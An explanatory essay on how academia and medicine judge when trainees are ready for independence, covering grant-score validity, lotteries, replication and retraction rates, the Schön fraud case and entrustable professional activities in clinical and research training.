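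### Whether scores predict what researchers produce

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared the scores of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations. The link held after they accounted for the investigator's earlier publications and grants, institution and career stage, so the reviewers knew something that the applicant's record didn't show. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that for each 10-point drop in score, a grant was 19 percent less likely to lead to a high-impact paper and 14 percent less likely to lead to a patent.

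Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They pointed out that many of the grants had scores too poor to win funding today, some of them beyond the 40th percentile, so they kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Among those, the score explained about 1 percent of the variance in citations. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited one would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

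Both results can be right, because Li and Agha's data included many grants with mediocre scores, and reviewers find it easier to tell a mediocre proposal from an excellent one than to rank excellent ones. Fang and colleagues agree that scores have some predictive power over the full range.

The two papers also measure different things. An average difference between groups can be substantial even when it is nearly useless for predicting a single case. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each percentile point of improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations on average, or about 96 for ten points. That is a lot, given that half the grants had fewer than 128. But the prediction for an individual grant was typically off by about 600 citations, because a few grants were cited enormously often and many hardly at all. A funder with thousands of grants might reasonably care about the 96. If Ruth's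 proposal scores ten points worse than her neighbor's, she can infer almost nothing from that about which of them will do better work.

Some of the 96 may have nothing to do with the reviewers' skill. Papers attracted more citations in later years, when paylines were also stricter, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Officials often cut the budgets of grants they funded as exceptions, which may have held back projects with poor scores. Citations are also a rough measure of good research, since people cite fashionable work and rarely cite a careful negative result.

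Both analyses have the selection problem, because neither could include projects that NIH turned down. Reviewers may be much better at spotting hopeless proposals than these data show.

### Applicants just above and below the line

The K99 figures could not separate the effect of winning a grant from the effect of being a better applicant. Bol and colleagues (2018) separated the two for early-career researchers in the Netherlands by comparing people on either side of a funding line. Applicants just above the line later received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, according to a summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. Winners had more resources to put into further applications, and losers often stopped applying. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which people who already have something get more of it.

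A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar effect on later research income for early-career medical researchers. Over the whole sample, winning funding made no other difference to academic output. But women who won improved their citations and influence in their field compared with women who did not win.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won R01 grants with 623 who narrowly missed. All had applied between 1990 and 2005. Beforehand, the two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics that the researchers checked, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

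Scientists who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to give up. One near miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. Those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and their papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. They also received $0.29 million less NIH money per person.

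Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap probably arose only partly because weaker scientists gave up, which would raise the average of the rest without anyone having improved. To test this explanation, they removed winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which favored the winners who remained, but the near misses still came out ahead. They conclude that failure itself may also have made people work harder or choose better.

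That second claim is less secure than the finding that many left. The comparison of highly cited papers counts each paper as separate evidence, though one prolific scientist may have written dozens of them. A stricter analysis, which tried to isolate the effect of falling just below the line, found a gain of 34 percent in citations per paper, but the result barely met the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of those who left the NIH system may also have continued doing good research elsewhere.

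Suppose Ruth's application falls just above the funding line and an equally good one from a rival falls just below. Ten years later Ruth has a large laboratory and several more grants, and her rival works in industry. The panel will feel that it chose well, but its decision helped produce the success that seems to confirm it. If the rival had stayed in academia and published better papers than Ruth, the panel might conclude that it chose badly. That would be just as unjustified, because the two were equally promising when the panel decided.

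A funder should therefore not use later grants to test its judgments. Highly cited papers are a better test, but only if the funder also counts the people who gave up. These studies also provide little evidence about applicants far from the funding cutoff, where reviewers may be right much more often.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognize weak proposals but can't reliably rank good ones, a funder could have them remove the weak ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest identifying the top 20 percent and choosing among them at random or according to the agency's priorities. Hamilton reports that Pier's team also proposed a partial lottery, and *Research Funding* argues for the idea at greater length. New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants by 2015.

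A lottery would save reviewers the work of ranking proposals they can barely tell apart. It would also make the funder's decisions much easier to study. Since only luck would separate winners from losers, any later difference between the two groups would be an effect of the grant. To test the reviewers' judgment as well, the funder could add a few rejected proposals to the draw.

A lottery has a downside if the scores contain even a little information. Suppose a funder can afford half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. The average percentile of the funded applications is about 5 if it picks the best-scoring half and about 10 if it draws lots. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, drawing lots means about 48 fewer citations per grant, although the true loss is smaller if changes over time inflated that figure. Fang and colleagues also found that grants at the 2nd percentile or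 better had significantly more citations than the rest, so it would make sense to fund those outright and draw lots for the others.

A lottery would still need a cutoff, because somebody has to decide which proposals may enter the draw, and reviewers disagree a great deal about proposals of middling quality. Erosheva and colleagues suggest instead that a second group of reviewers could compare only the top proposals with each other. Reviewers currently have to place each application on a scale that covers everything NIH receives, so they may never have tried hard to separate the best from the very good. A second review might work better than a lottery, but it needs a trial, and the extra effort would be wasted if the top proposals are equally promising.

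There is still very little evidence on whether research chosen by lottery turns out better or worse than research chosen by reviewers' rankings. Forscher and colleagues cite simulations in which a lottery sped up scientific discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked, but such results depend on what the simulations' designers assume about how good reviewers are.

Lotteries could also leave the Matthew effect in place. If Ruth wins a draw, she gets the same money, staff and preliminary data as she would if a panel had ranked her first, and a hiring committee may treat the grant as proof of merit. Funders could reduce the effect by announcing which grants they awarded by lot and by telling applicants who lost the draw that they had qualified for it.

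## What happens after a researcher is allowed to work independently?

Once Ruth wins her grant and sets up a laboratory, she no longer needs a supervisor's approval. But if she publishes a paper claiming that a new catalyst doubles the yield of a drug molecule, other chemists don't have to believe it just because she has a doctorate and a grant.

Independence in academia means freedom to choose one's own work, but it largely doesn't mean that other people take the results on trust. Journal referees review Ruth's paper as they would a student's. A drug company that wants to use the catalyst will try it on a small batch first, and a rival may repeat the experiment hoping to prove her wrong. People check a trusted colleague's surprising claim less carefully than a stranger's, but a good reputation doesn't exempt anyone from these checks.

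Other researchers don't have to believe a researcher's findings just because she has a doctorate, so examiners who pass an unreliable researcher aren't vouching for everything she publishes afterwards. They mostly risk wasting some money, a post and other people's time.

### How unevenly certified researchers perform

Conley and Onder (2014), in *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, studied people who earned economics doctorates in North America between 1986 and 2000. The sample covered 14,300 graduates of 154 institutions, according to *The productivity of PhDs* (2014). Conley and Onder converted what each graduate had published by six years after graduating into equivalents of one article in the *American Economic Review* (AER), a leading journal. The median graduate of the top ten departments had fewer than 0.03 AER equivalents.

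They equate a score of 0.1 with roughly one paper in a second-tier specialist journal over the six years. At most of the top ten departments, 60 percent of graduates scored below that. In a passage quoted in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, they estimate that only the top 10 to 20 percent of a typical class will build a record that might earn tenure at a medium-level research university. The rank of a graduate's department was a surprisingly poor predictor of later success.

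Their measure is harsh. *Surprisingly high non-success?* (2014), an economist's critique, points out that they give an article in the top economic history journal about 5 percent of the weight of an AER article and divide the credit for joint papers among the co-authors. Someone with ten such articles, four written alone, three with one co-author and three with two, would score (4 + 3/2 + 3/3) × 0.05, or about a third of one AER article. Many graduates also take jobs where employers judge them on internal reports, so they may be doing good research that isn't counted.

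The median shows that a doctorate from an excellent department is poor evidence that someone will publish much, though it doesn't show that half of these graduates can't do research. Publishing nothing is also fairly harmless to other researchers, because it doesn't mislead anybody.

An employer could wait for a longer record before deciding how good someone is. A study by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), helps to show how long. They model the number of citations a paper has after ten years as

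citations = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck, and Q is the scientist's ability to make something of it, which the model treats as constant over a career. A scientist with a Q of 4 who picks a project with a potential of 5 gets 20 citations, while a weaker scientist with a Q of 2 gets 40 if she happens to pick one with a potential of 20.

Q is the same for all of a scientist's papers while luck varies, so averaging over many papers reveals Q. Sinatra and colleagues work with logarithms, which turn the product of Q and luck into a sum. Luck then adds 0.93 to the variance of a single paper's log citations, and differences in Q between scientists add 0.21. The formula for averaging grant reviewers also works for papers. With these figures, one paper has a reliability of 0.18 as a measure of Q, three papers (about what a science thesis contains) have 0.40, and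 20 papers have 0.82.

Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in estimating Q falls below 10 percent after 20 papers, although their own variances seem to imply an error of about 20 percent. They also used scientists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers. (A scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of her papers have at least 15 citations each.) The true figure fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71 percent of scientists. If the model's margins of error were right, that share should have been about 95 percent. The test was also easy, because half of the 40 papers had been used to make the prediction.

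Few researchers have published 20 papers when a university first has to judge them, and a junior researcher's papers partly reflect the skill of whoever chose the questions. Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

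The main results cover 2,887 physicists who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so they leave out everyone who stopped sooner. Q may reflect a scientist's institution or education as well as ability. Citations don't show whether a paper was right.

### How many published results hold up

A referee normally reads a manuscript without repeating the work. Replication is a more demanding check, because other researchers test the same claim with new evidence. Many psychologists became worried about failed replications after the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported in 2015 that it had repeated a set of published studies and often failed to get the original result.

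A later project covered more fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The replications produced a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55 percent of the claims, or 49 percent when each paper was given equal weight. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

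Most of the replications had ample data to detect an effect of the original size, so far more than half should have succeeded if the original figures were accurate. But a replication can fail even if the original was right, because the new team may have changed something that mattered. The teams also tested only positive results, which tend to shrink when repeated because chance overestimates are more likely to reach significance. The success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen definitions of success.

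Even so, these papers had all passed peer review in well-known journals, and a reader who trusted them on that basis would have found that about half did not replicate. Earlier replication efforts in the social and behavioral sciences also succeeded about half the time, and researchers have found similar results in preclinical cancer biology.

Checking papers by replication is slow and rare. The replications came out 8 to 17 years after the original papers. They were part of a program that began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, who analyzed 3,900 papers, according to The New York Times (2026). The teams replicated about 4 percent of those papers.

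### How often journals retract papers, and how late

A journal retracts a paper to warn readers not to rely on it, usually because of misconduct or an error serious enough to invalidate the findings. Most failed replications aren't grounds for retraction, since a careful study can give a wrong answer by chance.

Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that journals and conferences had retracted 0.12 percent of the papers they published in 2021, or about one in 830. The rate had doubled every 5.6 years over three decades. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, now lists over 66,000 in its database.

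Venturini and colleagues found a median delay of about two years between publication and retraction for papers from the last decade of their data. The true delay is probably longer, because a 2019 paper that a journal will retract in 2032 isn't in the data yet. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found that median delays range from weeks to years depending on the publisher, and notes that retracted findings continue to appear in citations and public policy documents.

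A rising retraction rate may mean more bad papers or better detection. In Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, Ivan Oransky, a founder of Retraction Watch, mostly credits detection and compares it to cancer screening, which makes the disease look more common. Misconduct accounted for 60 percent of retractions as of April 2026. Oransky and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne think journals should retract more papers than they do. Mark Hanson, an immunologist, thinks retraction achieves little because scientists move on from bad work. He is probably right about specialists, who hear which results nobody can repeat, but a student new to the field or an official looking for evidence has no way of knowing this.

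### Jan Hendrik Schön

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön received his doctorate from the University of Konstanz in Germany in 1998. He then worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American company Lucent, where he published a paper every eight days on average. His papers claimed a remarkable number of breakthroughs in superconductivity and molecular electronics, but the claims were false.

Physics Today's *PhD Revoked* (2004) reports that a Konstanz commission later reviewed his thesis and found mistakes but no deliberate fraud. His examiners may therefore have judged it correctly, since examiners can't tell from an honest thesis that its author will fabricate data at his next job.

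His employer considered him hard-working and productive. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* reports that managers learned of some problems with his work in the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. This was a natural mistake, because careless scientists are surely far more common than fraudulent ones.

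The journals saw finished graphs, and Schön's co-authors had seen little more. Bell Labs appointed five scientists to investigate. Their *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found that other people supplied Schön with starting materials, but with minor exceptions he made every device, took every measurement and processed all the data alone. No colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results.

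Other physicists exposed Schön by reading his papers. In 2002 they noticed that graphs in two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature* looked alike (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*). Bell Labs set up its committee that May. The investigators could not check the results directly, because Schön had deleted virtually all of his raw data, reportedly for lack of computer memory, and none of his working devices survived. They examined the processed data behind the graphs instead.

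Beasley and colleagues found that Schön had used the same curves for different materials and had sometimes substituted mathematical functions for measurements. One figure, which supposedly showed superconductivity in a plastic, repeated identical curves several times. Schön said he had really observed the behavior and had only wanted to show it more convincingly. The investigators found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined, and Bell Labs fired him in September 2002.

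The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct. It also tried to decide whether they should have checked his work more, but found that scientists had no widely accepted standard for this. Collaborators normally assume that a colleague actually made the measurements he reports, and the gates rest on the same assumption. Ruth's examiners asked whether she understood her fresh-sample control but didn't ask her to prove she had run it.

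### Why Konstanz withdrew his doctorate

Konstanz withdrew the degree in 2004 under a state law that applies when the holder proves "unworthy" of it. Schön sued, and in 2010 a court in Freiburg ruled that the university lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to Universität Konstanz's *Verfahren um Entzug des Doktorgrades von Dr. Jan Hendrik Schön* (2010). A higher court reversed that decision the following year.

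The case ended a decade after he lost his doctorate, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint. The court's *Revocation of doctoral degree because of “unworthiness” only for scholarship-related offences* (2014) explains that a university may find someone unworthy only for misconduct connected with research, such as falsifying results. The court reasoned that a doctorate represents scientific qualifications, so universities should not revoke it to punish other bad behavior.

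The University of Konstanz has also withdrawn a law doctorate because its holder had not met the requirements at the time of the award. It withdrew Schön's doctorate for what he did after receiving it, although the original award may have been sound.

Even losing his title did not forbid him to do research, because physicists don't need a license. Losing his job at Bell Labs did far more to stop him. Researchers more often lose their independence when a grant runs out and no funder offers another. Formal findings of misconduct are rare. The US Office of Research Integrity, which handles cases in federally funded health research, reported two in 2025, according to The Scientist's *Retraction Watch* page. Bradford cites reviews of surveys from 2009 and 2021 that put the prevalence of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at about 2 and 3 percent, so there must be far more cases than the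 two found that year.

### Why academia can tolerate weak gates

Examiners pass nearly everyone, advisors exaggerate, and grant reviewers struggle to rank good proposals. Science still makes progress, and the evidence on careers and corrections suggests why, although this is an inference that none of these studies tested.

Most mistakes in judging readiness do limited damage. If a university wrongly judges Ruth ready, the most likely result is a few dull papers, or none, and a laboratory that somebody else could have used better. If she publishes a false result, a chemist who tries to build on it may lose six months. A much stricter standard that admitted only the apparent best would turn away many people who would have done well, because three papers are a poor guide to a scientist's later impact.

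Researchers also make most of their mistakes separately. Suppose five laboratories test Ruth's catalyst, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting the wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority are wrong is less than 1 percent. If the 10 percent is instead the chance that one supplier sold all five a contaminated ingredient, the chance that a majority are wrong is still 10 percent.

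Finally, other people can usually correct a published mistake, and often have a reason to. Schön controlled his data and devices, but outsiders could still compare his published graphs. Correction may take years, which is tolerable as long as nobody has to act on the result in the meantime.

These conditions don't hold everywhere. In cancer research, companies called paper mills sell authorship of manuscripts with fabricated or stolen data. Byrne found papers from apparently unrelated authors that all linked the same gene to different cancers and had nearly the same structure. A reader might take them for independent confirmation, but they may have come from one source. Paper mills accounted for a fifth of the retractions in health and basic life science between 2016 and 2025, and Oransky expects generative AI to make the problem worse.

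In clinical medicine, doctors may treat patients based on a result before anyone has corrected it, and a later retraction can't undo those treatments. According to Retraction Watch's *Cheers to 2025*, *The BMJ* retracted a trial it had published in July 2024, which compared giving drugs through a vein with giving them into a bone during cardiac arrest, because of severe discrepancies in how the researchers had assigned patients to groups. Retraction Watch also reports that another journal from the same publisher retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns, and that an Elsevier journal removed two papers on cesium as a cancer treatment after 42 years.

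Research on dangerous pathogens is a more extreme case, because a single accident could start an outbreak that no later study could reverse. Alignment research may be similar if a mistake leaves people unable to correct a powerful AI system. When mistakes could do this much harm, institutions tend to require approval before particular acts, even for senior researchers. A professor of medicine who has run her own laboratory for twenty years still needs an ethics committee's permission before she gives patients an experimental drug.

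## How does clinical entrustment differ from academic judgments of independence?

A surgeon's mistake can blind a patient, and no later study will undo the harm. But nobody can learn to operate without eventually operating alone. Medicine deals with this through clinical entrustment, in which supervisors let a trainee do a defined activity under a stated level of supervision and reduce supervision as the trainee improves.

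Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that training programs organize these decisions around entrustable professional activities (EPAs). *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015) defines an EPA as a unit of professional work that supervisors can hand over to a trainee once he has shown he can do it unsupervised. Many specialties have since published lists of EPAs, but programs have been slower to use them.

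### What an EPA specifies

An EPA describes a piece of work, not a quality of the person doing it. "Managing patients with cataract" is work that could appear in a job advertisement, while "communicates well" describes a person. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) also requires the work to be a real contribution to care, meaning that nobody has to check it again. If a supervisor always reviews a medical student's list of possible diagnoses before anyone acts on it, making the list is a useful exercise but not an EPA. A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it without a second check is doing a very small EPA.

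Ten Cate and Taylor recommend that a full description contain eight items:

1. a title
2. what the activity includes and excludes
3. what could go wrong
4. the most relevant areas of competence
5. the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience a trainee needs
6. the evidence supervisors should use
7. the level of supervision expected at each stage of training
8. how long the permission lasts if the trainee stops practicing

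The third item is there because assessors tend to promote a struggling trainee when they lack the evidence to fail him, and thinking about future patients makes it easier to hold him back. Thesis examiners are also reluctant to fail students, but they can seldom identify anyone a pass would harm, so they have less to weigh against the three or four years the student has spent.

### One trainee and one activity

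Suppose Omar is training as an eye surgeon, and one of his program's EPAs is managing patients with cataract, a clouding of the lens that surgeons treat by replacing the lens with an artificial one. The EPA covers examining patients, deciding whether surgery is worth the risk, explaining it to them, operating, and looking after them afterwards. His hospital limits the EPA to adults who have never had eye surgery, because earlier surgery makes the operation riskier.

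Ten Cate and Taylor describe five levels of supervision.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Omar's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | He watches his supervisor operate |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | She sits beside him, ready to take over |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available | She is working down the corridor |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | She isn't on hand |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | He sits beside somebody else |

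One morning in his second year, Omar does three operations smoothly, and his supervisor lets him start the fourth while she sees a patient down the corridor. This is an ad hoc decision that covers one patient on one day. She can base it on what she has just seen and how difficult the next eye looks.

A formal decision, which ten Cate calls summative, gives Omar standing permission to treat all such patients at level 3 or 4. It works more like a license, so ten Cate and Taylor want a committee to make it based on several kinds of evidence. Supervisors watch Omar work, discuss cases with him, read his notes and collect the opinions of nurses and patients. They then judge how much supervision he needs from now on, which requires predicting how he will perform as well as assessing what he has done.

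The amount of evidence required depends on the activity. For most of the smaller activities in its clerkships, Utrecht's medical school requires two recent satisfactory discussions and two satisfactory brief observations before a student moves to indirect supervision. For colonoscopy, Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study in which the usual rule was 140 supervised procedures, but all the trainees studied reached a 90 percent success rate only after 500. They also warn committees against simply counting assessments, because a trainee who has met the quota may still be unsafe.

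In the discussions, a supervisor finds out whether Omar knows what to do, understands why, knows the risks, and has a plan for an unusual patient. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" This resembles the viva question about what Ruth would have concluded if her fresh sample had kept its activity. But Omar's supervisor can watch him with the next difficult patient to see whether he does what he said.

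Supervisors weigh five qualities when they decide whether to trust a trainee:

- **Capability:** he can do the task in varied circumstances and in reasonable time.
- **Reliability:** he works conscientiously and predictably.
- **Integrity:** he tells the truth and puts patients first.
- **Humility:** he knows his limits, asks for help and learns from mistakes.
- **Agency:** he acts on a problem even if it isn't strictly his job.

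Suppose Omar tears the membrane behind a patient's lens. If he is capable, he can deal with the tear, but his supervisor also learns a lot from whether he calls her at once and records the tear accurately. Thesis examiners mostly see capability, and Schön's examiners could not have foreseen his fraud. However, the five qualities come from research on what leads supervisors to trust trainees. That research doesn't establish how well supervisors can judge these qualities, or that trainees who have them harm fewer patients.

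Omar's permission to treat cataracts doesn't extend to his other work. Ten Cate and Taylor illustrate this with a chart for an imaginary trainee, Jones. Early in the third year, Jones may supervise juniors in one activity and do a second unsupervised, but needs a supervisor nearby for a third and in the room for a fourth. *Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition* makes the same point about EPAs, which let trainees take on each responsibility when they are ready. In academia, even the K99/R00 award makes a researcher's whole program independent at once.

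Giving trainees responsibility gradually also protects their later patients. Ten Cate and colleagues argue that if trainees never take responsibility until they qualify, they will make their first independent decisions when nobody is there to correct them. Doctoral students described the same problem when they complained of too much "hand-holding".

### When permission lapses

Suppose Omar now spends three years in a laboratory and performs no operations. Ten Cate and colleagues recommend that permission for an activity expire after one to five years without practice, depending on the activity. Heads of surgical training programs have reported a marked loss of skill in trainees who return from research fellowships of one to three years. Omar would then work under supervision again until he had regained trust, or leave cataract surgery to others.

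Ten Cate and Taylor acknowledge that a training program can set these expiry dates but can't punish a qualified doctor who ignores them, unless a regulator makes them a rule. Permission can also become outdated when a trainee moves to another hospital. A trainee who delivers babies unsupervised at a general hospital may need supervision again at a specialist center where every case is complicated.

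A doctorate never expires. If Ruth spends fifteen years as a dean, she will still be formally qualified to lead a research project, although a grant panel would probably notice the gap in her research.

### Whether supervisors agree

In *Validity of Level of Supervision Scales* (2018), Mink, Schwartz and colleagues tested this kind of rating on more than 1,000 American pediatric fellows, doctors training in a branch of children's medicine. Program directors rated how much supervision each fellow needed in six activities. A committee at each program then rated the same fellows without seeing the director's ratings.

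The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the activity. The comparable figure for a single reviewer of NIH grant applications was 0.34, even when the weak applications were included. But grant reviewers are usually strangers working separately, whereas a director and a committee know the same fellow and have often heard the same stories about her. Some directors also sat on the committee. The fellows ranged from beginners to people about to finish, so there were large differences for the raters to agree on.

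Ratings rose with each year of training and from autumn to spring. This would happen if they measured readiness, but also if directors assumed that third-year fellows need less supervision. The instructions were to rate what a fellow could be trusted to do, not only what someone had seen her do. Mink, Schwartz and colleagues didn't check whether fellows with higher ratings made fewer mistakes with patients, so the study supports the reliability of these judgments much more than their predictive validity.

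### The two systems side by side

Ten Cate and his co-authors don't compare clinical entrustment with academic judgments of independence, so the comparison below is an inference from their account and from the evidence on theses, letters, postdocs and grants.

| | Clinical entrustment | Academic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | One activity at one level of supervision | A person's degree, post or grant |
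| Evidence | Repeated observation of the work itself, with discussions and colleagues' reports | A thesis, papers, letters and a proposal |
| Feedback on errors | Often within minutes to weeks, and often clear | Often after years, and often ambiguous |
| Who is harmed by an error | A patient, sometimes permanently | Usually funders, colleagues and the researcher |
| Scope | A stated activity with stated limits | Any question the researcher can get resources for |
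| Ease of reversal | A supervisor can return to the room the same day | Universities almost never revoke degrees, and a grant may run for five years |

The last row is about whether the permission can be reversed, not whether the harm can. Omar's supervisor can stop him operating, but may be unable to restore the sight of a patient he has already treated. Ruth will keep her doctorate, but other chemists can discard her mistaken result once they find the error. Each system is strict where its mistakes are hardest to undo, although this doesn't show that anyone designed it that way.

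The academic column also makes academic practice look too uniform. An advisor observes a student's work repeatedly, as a clinical supervisor does, and many advisors hand over tasks one at a time. But advisors don't usually define the tasks, record their decisions or ask a colleague to confirm them. When Ruth applies for a job, her advisor summarizes five years of these decisions in a letter that calls her outstanding.

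### Does medicine certify procedures and academia judgment?

Medicine may be able to hand over work in pieces partly because it certifies procedures, such as removing a lens, while academia has to certify judgment. Mink, Schwartz and colleagues note that most surgical EPAs are specific procedures, for which supervision scales may be easier to apply. They could not find one scale that suited all six of their own activities, so they wrote a separate one for each.

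But they did write them, mostly for activities that depend on judgment. These included leading a team, consulting other specialists, and handing patients over to another doctor, which requires deciding what the next doctor most needs to know. At the lower levels of the handover scale, a fellow only watches or has a supervisor present. At higher levels, a supervisor checks the information afterwards, first for some simple and complex cases and then only for some complex ones.

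Psychiatry has few procedures, but psychiatrists still hand over responsibility to trainees. Boyce, Spratt and colleagues (2011), in *Using entrustable professional activities to guide curriculum development in psychiatry training*, surveyed specialists in Australia and New Zealand. Most would let trainees assess patients' risk, manage emergencies, start common medications and discharge patients with schizophrenia by the end of their first year of specialist training. The survey shows what psychiatrists would be willing to entrust, but not whether trainees would do it safely. Diagnosis and triage (deciding which patient to see first) are also judgments, and so is deciding not to operate, which may be the hardest part of Omar's EPA.

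A better explanation is that clinical errors tend to show sooner and more clearly. If Omar tears a membrane, he and his supervisor know immediately. If he chooses the wrong lens strength, the patient will complain within weeks. But if Ruth spends four years on an unimportant question, she may still get four respectable papers out of it, and nobody will ever see what she would have found by studying a more important one.

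Outcomes aren't always informative in medicine, however. Suppose one in 200 patients discharged by a careful psychiatric trainee comes to serious harm within a month, and a careless trainee doubles the rate to one in 100. After 100 discharges each, the careful trainee has a 61 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 37 percent chance. A supervisor who waited for outcomes would learn little, and patients could be harmed during the wait.

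She can do better by interviewing the same patient herself and comparing her conclusion with the trainee's. She can do this within an hour and repeat it with dozens of patients. An advisor can likewise plan a control himself before looking at Ruth's plan. But if they disagree about which question is worth the next four years, he has no quick way to find out who is right, and his own track record may include only a handful of such choices.

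How quickly errors show varies within medicine and academia as well as between them. A bug that crashes a research program may show within a day, while a missed early cancer can stay hidden for years if the patient changes hospitals. If the explanation is right, supervisors in both fields should judge readiness better for activities where errors show quickly than for those where errors stay hidden. None of the studies above tested this, but a hospital could do so by comparing how well its ratings predict performance in each kind of activity.

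### Attempts to write EPAs for research

American pediatric fellows have to do scholarly work as well as treat patients. Scholarship was the seventh activity common to their specialties, but Mink, Schwartz and colleagues left it out of their study because nobody had fully developed it yet. A follow-up paper, *Competencies, Milestones, and a Level of Supervision Scale for Entrustable Professional Activities* (Mink, Myers and colleagues, 2018), identifies eight competencies that matter when deciding whether to trust someone with scholarship. Each competency has five milestones, which describe performance from novice to expert, and a separate scale sets out five levels of supervision.

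Mink, Myers and colleagues started from the Researcher Development Framework, a general description of researchers' abilities published by the British organization Vitae. They circulated three drafts among people experienced in different kinds of scholarship until there was broad agreement. The result treats scholarship as one activity. But ten Cate and colleagues advise against treating "care for acute or new patients" as one activity because it is too broad for a focused decision, and scholarship seems at least as broad.

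*Developing Entrustable Professional Activities for the Training of Translational Scientists* (Weggemans, ter Haar and colleagues, 2021) divides research more finely, into 17 activities in seven sections. Translational scientists try to turn laboratory findings into treatments. After a focus group in 2018, an international panel of 22 experts rated proposed activities and their descriptions in two rounds. Consensus required at least 80 percent agreement, which the panel reached on 89 percent of the items in the first round and on all of them in the second.

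One of them, which ten Cate and Taylor reprint, is "Obtaining Research Finances". It covers finding suitable funds, working with grant support staff, writing a proposal with a budget, and defending it in writing or before a panel. The task has a clear beginning and end, and a supervisor can read the proposal. Entrusting it to Ruth would mean letting her submit the proposal without approval from anyone in her laboratory. The funder would still decide whether she got the money.

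Zaeri and Gandomkar (2022), in *Developing entrustable professional activities for doctoral graduates in health professions education*, produced a list for people with doctorates in how to train health workers. Graduates and examiners in Iran agreed on 24 activities, six of them in research and scholarship:

- identifying educational needs and translating them into research
- conducting and analyzing research
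- collaborating with, directing and supervising research teams
- writing, publishing and communicating scientific reports
- reviewing research and scholarship
- consulting on research and scholarship

In the final round of Zaeri and Gandomkar's study, 35 people rated each activity's importance from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counted as agreement, and at least 34 of the 35 gave each of the six activities one of those ratings. Gandomkar, Zaeri and ten Cate (2022) surveyed an international panel on the subject over three rounds in *Expectations for PhDs in health professions education*.

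The Iranian experts agreed that conducting research is important for someone with a research degree, as one would expect. They didn't assess any students, so their high agreement doesn't show whether two supervisors would agree that a particular student was ready. They also learned the average ratings from the first round before giving their second, which tends to bring opinions together whether or not the majority is right.

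There is little sign that anyone has tested whether supervisors' resulting decisions about research trainees are reliable or predict later work. Mink, Myers and colleagues named a validity study of their supervision scale as the next step. *Overview of most literature about EPAs and related concepts 2005–2025*, a bibliography based on a PubMed search, lists only the translational-science paper under research EPAs and four more papers under master's and doctoral training, including the scholarship scale and both papers by Gandomkar and Zaeri. None of the five titles suggests such a test, but the bibliography doesn't claim to be complete, so one may exist. The University of Michigan has built 20 EPAs into the assessment of a master's degree in health professions education, but that doesn't show that the method works.

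Such a test would be easier to run in research than in surgery, because no hospital could let surgeons rated unready operate alone, whereas a bad experimental design on paper wastes only an afternoon. Two supervisors could separately rate whether each of 60 students was ready to design an experiment alone. All 60 would then design one without help, and judges who didn't know the ratings would score the designs. Including the students rated unready would avoid a selection problem.

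### Which parts of research could be handed over one at a time?

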